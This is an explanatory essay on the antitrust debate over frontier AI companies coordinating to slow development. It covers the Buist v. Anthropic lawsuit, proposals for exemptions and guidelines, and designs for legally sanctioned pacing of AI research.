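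*Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Republican senators criticised the idea on the same day. Their party was divided, since Banks had co-written the July amendment. By October the administration was calling the companies' efforts "moat-digging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to talk.

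### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They asked for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

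Stan notes that the plaintiffs relied on executives' public statements and press reports, and had no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treated Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' favourable responses as acceptance. They did not accuse the companies of faking their concern about safety.

Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it shows that rivals were talking. But companies can discuss safety for weeks without promising to slow down. The plaintiffs also make the weaker argument that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the conduct was legally risky. A company that asks for permission may be trying to obey the law, and judges would discourage such requests by treating them as evidence of guilt.

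The plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They had little choice, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961. The companies can therefore jointly ask the government to limit how fast they develop AI, though antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing on a limit among themselves.

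News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss it. If they do, the judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide whether those claims plausibly suggest an agreement. If the case survives, the plaintiffs will still have to prove how much better the models would have been without the alleged agreement, which will be hard.

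The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in late September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its terms were to press ahead and "police yourselves", as Basu (2026) put it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A president's approval does not create an antitrust exemption. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had gone along with it. The accord still carries little legal risk, because a company can audit itself without limiting what it sells.

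### Is the exemption necessary or a ruse?

Felstead argues that uncertainty does harm even when an agreement is legal. He cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, but one of his proposals would amend a law that protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and from triple damages. The law does not protect agreements to limit output. Felstead would extend it to those that reduce a demonstrated risk, expire after a set time and are open to review.

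Daniel Hanley, who has worked as a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, and Arnav Rao took the opposite side in the *Washington Monthly* on 7 October. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request "a ruse", but they proposed a structure for holding safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They therefore agree with Felstead that rivals may need to discuss safety, but not on whether the law has to change first.

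The companies' behaviour supports Hanley and Rao on ordinary cooperation, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information and holding talks without an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. Felstead has the better argument about a binding pause, which would put the companies at serious risk of losing in court. *Buist* also lends some support to his claim about uncertainty, since consumers sued within a week of the public statements.

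The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most were closer to Hanley and Rao. They opposed a formal exemption but saw some use for guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert warned that some industries had used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber chose the experts and did not attach names to their answers, so the survey is not representative. It does show that opposition to an exemption extends well beyond antimonopoly groups.

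### Where safety advocates stand

Many safety advocates want the government to control the pace of AI development. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to do this. A week later, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group worried about human extinction, proposed starting with domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

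Some safety advocates also think the companies would agree to too little. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help improve later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the offer inadequate and compared Amodei to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows down slightly when he should stop.

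Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown would help a leader protect its position, whatever its motives for wanting one. Both antimonopoly and safety advocates could accept that argument.

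Safety advocates and antimonopoly advocates might disagree about a company-run slowdown if Congress did nothing. A safety advocate who expects a disaster soon may prefer a slowdown run by four companies to none. An antimonopoly advocate is more likely to fear that the companies would keep cooperating after the danger had passed.

### Is rivalry the danger or the safeguard?

In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers, who had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the government was right, the arrangement delayed cleaner cars, and competition would have protected the public.

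Amodei thinks rivalry can also make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Agreeing on a common standard could weaken this pressure, because no company would gain by exceeding the standard.

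But job candidates and customers put little pressure on companies over harms to strangers, and more competition can increase the danger of those harms. A race to be first to automate AI research may not protect people the way competition over reliability or safeguards does.

An agreement cannot easily slow the race to build more capable models without also limiting competition for customers, because customers want more capable models. Its effects therefore depend heavily on what the companies agree to delay. If they delayed only public release, customers would wait for better models while the companies kept using those models for research. This would do little about the self-improvement that worries Amodei, and it would widen the gap between the leading companies and everyone else. If they delayed using new models for AI research but still sold them, customers would lose much less. That delay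 would address the danger more directly, and antimonopoly advocates would have more reason to tolerate it.

A company outside an agreement also has a reason to expose a competitor's accident, while companies that had vouched for one another's safety might all want to keep it quiet. Any exemption would therefore need independent inspectors who could report problems to the public or at least to several governments.

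### Designs that might satisfy both camps

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, so he might support clearer rules for safety work even though he is suspicious of an exemption. The agencies could state in new guidelines that sharing incident reports is normally legal, but the guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

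Companies could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. During the pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A similar deadline would suit AI, though companies could still face private lawsuits over a plan the department had approved.

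The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, offers a stricter model. The president can authorise competitors to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, which gives them a legal defence against antitrust suits. A federal official must chair the meetings where they write the agreement, officials from the Justice Department and the FTC must attend, and someone must keep a full transcript. An agreement ends after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is uncertain whether slowing AI would count as national defence, and a president who saw the idea as a way for leading companies to keep out competitors would be unlikely to try.

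| Design | Could it cover a joint pause? | Would it give companies a defence against private lawsuits? | When would it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Probably not | No | When the agencies withdraw them |
| Business review letter | Only if the department accepts the plan | No | When the department changes its mind |
| Schiff–Banks amendment | Yes, after notice to the attorney general | Yes, if they prove their purpose | No end date |
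| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly | Yes, if they follow its rules | After five years, unless renewed |
| Pause ordered by Congress | Yes | Yes | When Congress chooses |

Congress could add the Defense Production Act's safeguards to the Schiff–Banks amendment. Officials would attend the talks, any pause would expire after a few months unless the officials renewed it, and the companies would publish minutes. The published minutes would have to leave out details that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. State attorneys general could receive the full version, so that one federal official could not protect a cartel by ignoring the cartel's conduct.

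A pause ordered by law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The law he has in mind would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's voluntary 14, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Because it announced that delay unilaterally, the delay alone would not violate section 1.

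*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it, and that policymakers may rush into a flawed version if these questions stay open. The details would also determine which companies benefit. If the waiting period applied only to models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's does, it would slow the leaders and give challengers time to catch up. If it applied to every model above a fixed level of computing power, Google could continue its research with a strong older model while a new competitor waited to use its first model. Antimonopoly advocates would have good reason to insist on the narrower rule. Safety advocates might resist it, because a challenger that had almost caught up could be just as dangerous as the leader.
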